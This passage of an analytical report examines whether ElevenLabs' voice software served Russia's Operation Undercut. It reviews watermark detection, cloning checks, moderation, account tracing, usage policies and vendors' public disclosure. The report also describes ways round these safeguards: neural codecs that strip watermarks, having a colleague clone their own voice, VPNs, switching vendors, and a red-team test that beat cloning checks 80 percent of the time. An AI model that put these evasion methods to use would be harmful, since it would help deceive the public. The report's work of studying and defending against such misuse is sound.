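ElevenLabs' answer to this problem is a watermark, a signal that its software hides in the audio as it generates it. A detector can then look for a deliberate mark instead of inferring the source from accidental traces. Sood (2026) reported in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID* that the company chose Google DeepMind's SynthID in June 2026. In *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, ElevenLabs' Fletcher describes an inaudible pattern, unique to each file, that survives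 compression, trimming and changes of speed. Fletcher adds that nobody can copy it onto audio from another source, which should make false accusations harder. According to the announcement, SynthID had a high detection rate and few false positives in the company's own benchmarks, but ElevenLabs published no figures.

ElevenLabs' watermark cannot show where Undercut's 2024 voices came from. The company's *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* states that no audio from before June 2026 has the watermark. ElevenLabs first applied it to text-to-speech by free users and to some paid features, and planned to cover all subscriptions and audio products during July.

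Along with the watermark, ElevenLabs introduced the Audio Detector, which is free to account holders. It looks for a watermark first and, if it finds none, runs the old classifier. ElevenLabs' *Audio detector* states that either one can produce a positive result. Anyone who uploaded an Undercut video from 2024 would therefore still be relying on the old classifier, with the same error rates. According to the documentation, the classifier "may produce false positives or miss modified audio".

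The Audio Detector can also return a negative result for a voice made with an ElevenLabs account, because ElevenLabs' platform offers other companies' models, whose output generally carries no ElevenLabs watermark. The Cloudflare case is the reverse, since the software is ElevenLabs' but the customer account belongs to another company.

Researchers also have to check each vendor's audio separately. Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public in October 2026. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) lists Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao as the companies it covers, with Apple to follow. ElevenLabs is not on that list, although Google had named it as a SynthID partner in July (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). ElevenLabs confirms that no other platform can currently detect its watermarks. A shared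 detector would be more useful for a campaign thought to use several voice services, because one upload could check for all of them.

A determined operator might also remove the mark. Neural codecs, which compress speech and then regenerate it with a neural network, can destroy watermarks. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) found that training a watermark against certain codecs gave promising resistance to others not used in training, but its experiments do not show how well SynthID would resist codecs. Undercut's operators, who left an advertisement and a recording button in one of their videos, may not go to that much trouble, but they could switch to a voice service without a watermark, which would require no technical skill.

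## What ElevenLabs said and which safeguards apply

ElevenLabs does not appear to have commented publicly on Operation Undercut. It had not responded to requests for comment when TechCrunch published its article in December 2024, according to ARPU's summary of the article, *AI Voice Generation Used in Russian Influence Campaign*. Ukrainska Pravda and dev.ua quoted no reply either, and there is no sign of a later statement or announced ban in Polish, Ukrainian or American coverage.

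ElevenLabs announced in early 2024 that it would block politicians' voices. This was months before Recorded Future named Undercut, so the measure cannot have been a response to that report. But *ElevenLabs AI service translated Zelensky's interview with Lex Fridman*, from the Ukrainian technology site Mezha, lists the Russian campaign among several scandals and reports that ElevenLabs responded to "these incidents" with measures such as blocking politicians' voices.

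ElevenLabs' silence is not an admission, since the company may have ignored the report, found that the voices were not its own, or closed an account without telling anyone. It may also be declining to discuss individual cases, as it did after the Biden robocall.

A voice company can refuse to generate a narration (prevention), notice a customer misusing the service (detection), or tell the public what it found (disclosure). ElevenLabs has written a good deal about prevention and detection but much less about disclosure.

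### Checks on cloned voices

ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), published in July and updated in October, describes five kinds of safeguard: No-Go Voices, Voice CAPTCHA, moderation, enforcement and tracing. A campaign like Undercut would test these safeguards if, for example, a customer picked a ready-made voice from the company's library and pasted in a misleading script about Ukraine.

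The first two safeguards, No-Go Voices and Voice CAPTCHA, would not stop a customer who uses a ready-made voice, because both check recordings that customers upload for cloning. No-Go Voices screens those recordings and is meant to block the voices of public officials, candidates and celebrities. Voice CAPTCHA has the customer read a newly generated text aloud and compares that recording with the uploaded sample, to check that the voice is the customer's own. An operator who wanted a custom narrator could probably pass both checks by having a willing colleague clone their own voice.

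These checks matter more for campaigns such as Operation Overload, but a 2024 test found that ElevenLabs failed to block the voices of major EU politicians. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (May 2024), researchers tried 40 times to make each of six tools produce false statements in politicians' voices. ElevenLabs was the only tool that recognised and blocked American and British politicians. Speechify and PlayHT blocked nothing. Descript, Invideo AI and VEED, whose ready-made presenters later appeared in Undercut's Moldovan videos, required users to upload a specific spoken statement first, but the researchers got around this in most attempts. The center's press release, *Leading AI voice cloning tools easily manipulated to produce convincing election disinformation*, puts the overall success rate at 80 percent.

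The EU gap reflects how ElevenLabs built its list. In early 2024 the company said that No-Go Voices would cover candidates for president or prime minister, "starting with those in the US and the UK". By the autumn the list covered hundreds of candidates, officials and celebrities, and the 2026 description has no national limit. ElevenLabs does not say which countries' politicians are now on the list, so the 2024 result does not show whether ElevenLabs would block a clone of a French or German minister today. Voice CAPTCHA may also be newer than Undercut's first videos, since neither of ElevenLabs' 2024 election posts mentions it.

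ElevenLabs described one other check in *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024), written shortly before the US vote in November. It said that everyone who used its cloning tools had to give contact and payment details, which helped it block sign-ups linked to fraud or "high-risk geographies". It did not name Russia or describe such a check for people who used only ready-made voices. According to the company's price list, which Mezha printed in early 2025, a free account included about ten minutes of speech a month in 32 languages.

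### Judging a script

Moderation is the first of the five safeguards that would apply to an anonymous narrator. ElevenLabs' automated systems can block some content before the software generates it and sort finished audio for human review. In the 2026 post, ElevenLabs says these systems screen for content such as child sexual abuse, hate speech, and scams and fraud. The list omits political deception but is not meant to be complete. ElevenLabs already had a classifier for political content in 2024, so it could probably have flagged a script about President Zelensky as political while Undercut was running.

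It is much harder to recognise that such a script is deceptive. One Undercut video in Recorded Future's collection covered JD Vance's remark that "no one has tried to kill Kamala Harris". Vance did say that, and any news programme could have voiced the same sentence. The title of another video warned that Israel could not rely on an ally "more interested in politics than our safety". This is an opinion, and the false part is the word "our". A moderator could not detect that without knowing that the customer worked for a Moscow public relations firm. The stories about Ukrainian officials' villas contain factual claims, which a moderator could in principle check. The BBC and DFRLab had exposed similar stories in December 2023, and a system that compared new scripts with known hoaxes might have caught some of Undercut's versions.

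ElevenLabs could have avoided these judgments by blocking all political speech, but it would have lost legitimate work. For example, its software dubbed the interview in Mezha's title so that people could listen in Ukrainian, English or Russian. In it, Zelensky talked to the American podcaster Lex Fridman for three hours about the war, NATO and US military aid. A filter that blocked those subjects would have blocked the dubbing along with the propaganda.

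A customer's behaviour over time would probably reveal more than any one script. Someone who orders short, hostile narrations about Ukraine in German, French, Polish and Turkish week after week looks unusual, although a translation agency with one bad client might look similar.

ElevenLabs also sees less evidence of what its users are doing than a chatbot company does. In a case that OpenAI described in August 2026, the operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and told it to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. In another case, in October, operators mostly used the chatbot to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). People who only need a voice don't have to reveal this much. They can paste in a finished German script, and the company sees only that text, the chosen voice and the account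 details. It would be unfair to expect ElevenLabs to find as many operations unaided as OpenAI does, so outside tips are more valuable to it. ElevenLabs said in 2024 that it worked with external threat-intelligence teams and had set up channels for sharing information with governments and other companies.

### What the rules prohibit

If ElevenLabs' software voiced Undercut's videos, they broke the company's rules by late 2024. At the start of that year, its stated ban on political campaigning applied to campaigning that involved impersonation, chatbots or robocalls, and so did not cover an anonymous narrator in a TikTok-style video. ElevenLabs then revised its policy to prohibit political campaigning in general, including "promoting or advocating for a particular candidate, issue, or position". That wording covers videos that promoted the AfD or argued against aid to Ukraine, even if everything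 in them was true. It would also cover a charity's appeal for more aid, so ElevenLabs must have had wide discretion over when to enforce the rule.

ElevenLabs has since changed its rules again. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that in May 2026 the policy's provision on deception focused on political and electoral disinformation, with voters, candidates and officials as its examples. The site also lists a provision on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and notes that ElevenLabs didn't specify what volume or pattern of use would turn ordinary mass production into a violation. ConductAtlas was paraphrasing a version that ElevenLabs replaced in October, so its reports are weak evidence of the current wording. If the provision on deception still focuses on elections, it would fit some of Undercut's videos poorly, because a clip mocking the Paris Olympics or the Abrams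 tank may deceive people without concerning any vote.

ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, in the version of 9 October 2026, still lets the company act. Its categories are not exhaustive, an attempted violation counts as a violation, and reviewers consider the content's purpose and circumstances. An accurate quotation can therefore break the policy if the customer uses it to deceive. The policy also covers people who use the software through a reseller or another company's product, although ElevenLabs would presumably need that company's help to identify them.

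Government bodies now need written approval for any use of the service. This rule would clearly cover Russia's Presidential Administration, but it is less clear whether it would cover SDA, a private contractor. ElevenLabs counts organisations that a state partly owns or controls as government entities if they perform public functions. But a covert operator is unlikely to apply for approval.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bases its rule on conduct instead of subject matter. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathers scattered provisions into one section on deceptive campaigns "of any kind", political or commercial, which covers attempts to hide who is behind a message or to amplify it through fake accounts. This describes Undercut almost exactly. A reviewer applying it would not have to decide whether a video about tanks was election content or whether its quotations were fair,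 but would still need evidence of the fake accounts, which exist on other companies' platforms.

### Tracing a voice to an account

Tracing works as well for a ready-made voice as for a clone. In early 2024 ElevenLabs said that its systems had "always" allowed it to trace audio to the account that generated it, so this safeguard existed throughout the period that Recorded Future studied. Tracing requires someone to find a suspicious clip first, and Recorded Future had found hundreds of public ones. If the company's description is accurate and it still had the relevant records, it could have determined whether the classifier's match was correct and what else the same account had produced, including any narrations in languages or campaigns that nobody had yet connected to Undercut.

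However, identifying an account may not reveal who is behind it, because the owner may have given a false name or worked as a freelancer for a client they knew little about. Payment records and login addresses can help, but the Russian operators that OpenAI caught in 2026 had used VPNs to hide their location because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia.

The company also began attaching signed metadata to its audio in 2024, so that platforms that support the metadata standard could label it as AI-generated. The metadata is stored in the file, not in the sound, so editors often lose it when they mix the narration into a new video. ElevenLabs later added a watermark that is meant to survive such editing.

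Once ElevenLabs identifies an offender, it can remove content, suspend or close the account, and report the matter to the authorities. Customers can appeal. The company does not say how often it has taken any of these steps against people running influence operations.

### Telling the public

OpenAI has published this kind of information for more than two years. Its *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) announced that the company had closed accounts linked to several operations, including the accounts that tied Undercut's 9gag posts to Doppelgänger.

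OpenAI's newer reports are more detailed. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), from August, describes accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community in Israel with an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. OpenAI's investigators began with a set of AI-generated social media posts and followed them to the institute's website, where 34 of the 36 articles they sampled were copies of other people's work. They printed examples of the posts and rated the operation at the lower end of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, one step above Undercut.

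In October OpenAI described a Russian operation in Latin America that had a fake research centre and, apparently, local employees who did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to write forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online. OpenAI had found the scripts, while whoever supplied the voices would have held a different part of the evidence.

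ElevenLabs does not appear to publish anything comparable. The safety posts on its website cover safeguards, partnerships and detection tools, and none of the easy-to-find ones examines a named influence operation. The company may share findings privately with governments or researchers, as its 2024 post suggests, but outsiders could not check or build on them.

OpenAI's reports are limited because the company chooses which cases to publish and has an interest in showing that its products did little harm. In May 2024, for example, it announced that its services had not significantly increased the operations' audience. Other researchers can examine the public posts, but not the account data. Even so, the public would have learned more about Undercut's voices from a short ElevenLabs report giving the number of accounts, the dates and the languages than it did from all the press coverage.

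In its report's summary, Recorded Future said that commercial AI providers play a key role in investigating operations such as Undercut and must continue to "monitor, block, and deter abuse". But none of the four recommendations at the end of the report is for AI companies, and two recommend Recorded Future's own products.

### When operators change tools

Blocking one customer may achieve little if the customer can switch to another voice service. Undercut's operators probably used several already, and in the 2024 cloning test some of ElevenLabs' competitors had no effective safeguards. A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2024 as "Stop News" had returned a year later. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), the operators were also using other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube and other sites.

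Operators can also avoid vendors by running models on their own computers, where no company can cut off their access. In September 2025 Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, the network whose Hamas video Undercut's operators had reposted, was running its own language models based on Llama 3, which Meta lets people download. Language models produce text, not speech, so this does not show that Undercut's operators could replace ElevenLabs as easily. But downloadable speech models exist too, and the narration in short propaganda videos does not have to be very good.

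Banning the operators' accounts would probably not stop them, but it would take up some of their time, since they would have to open new accounts and choose new voices. A company that kept finding them could make that a regular nuisance. The direct financial cost would be small. The 233 scripts in Recorded Future's sample would come to just under four hours of speech if each lasted a minute, and at the prices Mezha listed, two months of an $11 subscription would have covered them. Recorded Future judged that exposing SDA's operations had "very likely imposed costs", including forced moves to new infrastructure and frustrated sponsors. That judgment covers public exposure by journalists, governments and researchers together, and does not isolate the effect of losing an AI account.

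The better argument for vendor action is that it produces evidence, and operators who use several services can leave more of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video software. Those prompts gave OpenAI evidence that the operators were also using other vendors. If ElevenLabs had traced the Undercut clips and published what it found, other voice companies could have searched their own records for the same scripts. This works only while operators depend on commercial services. If SDA moved its narration to a model on its own machines, investigators would have only the published videos and whatever leaked from SDA.
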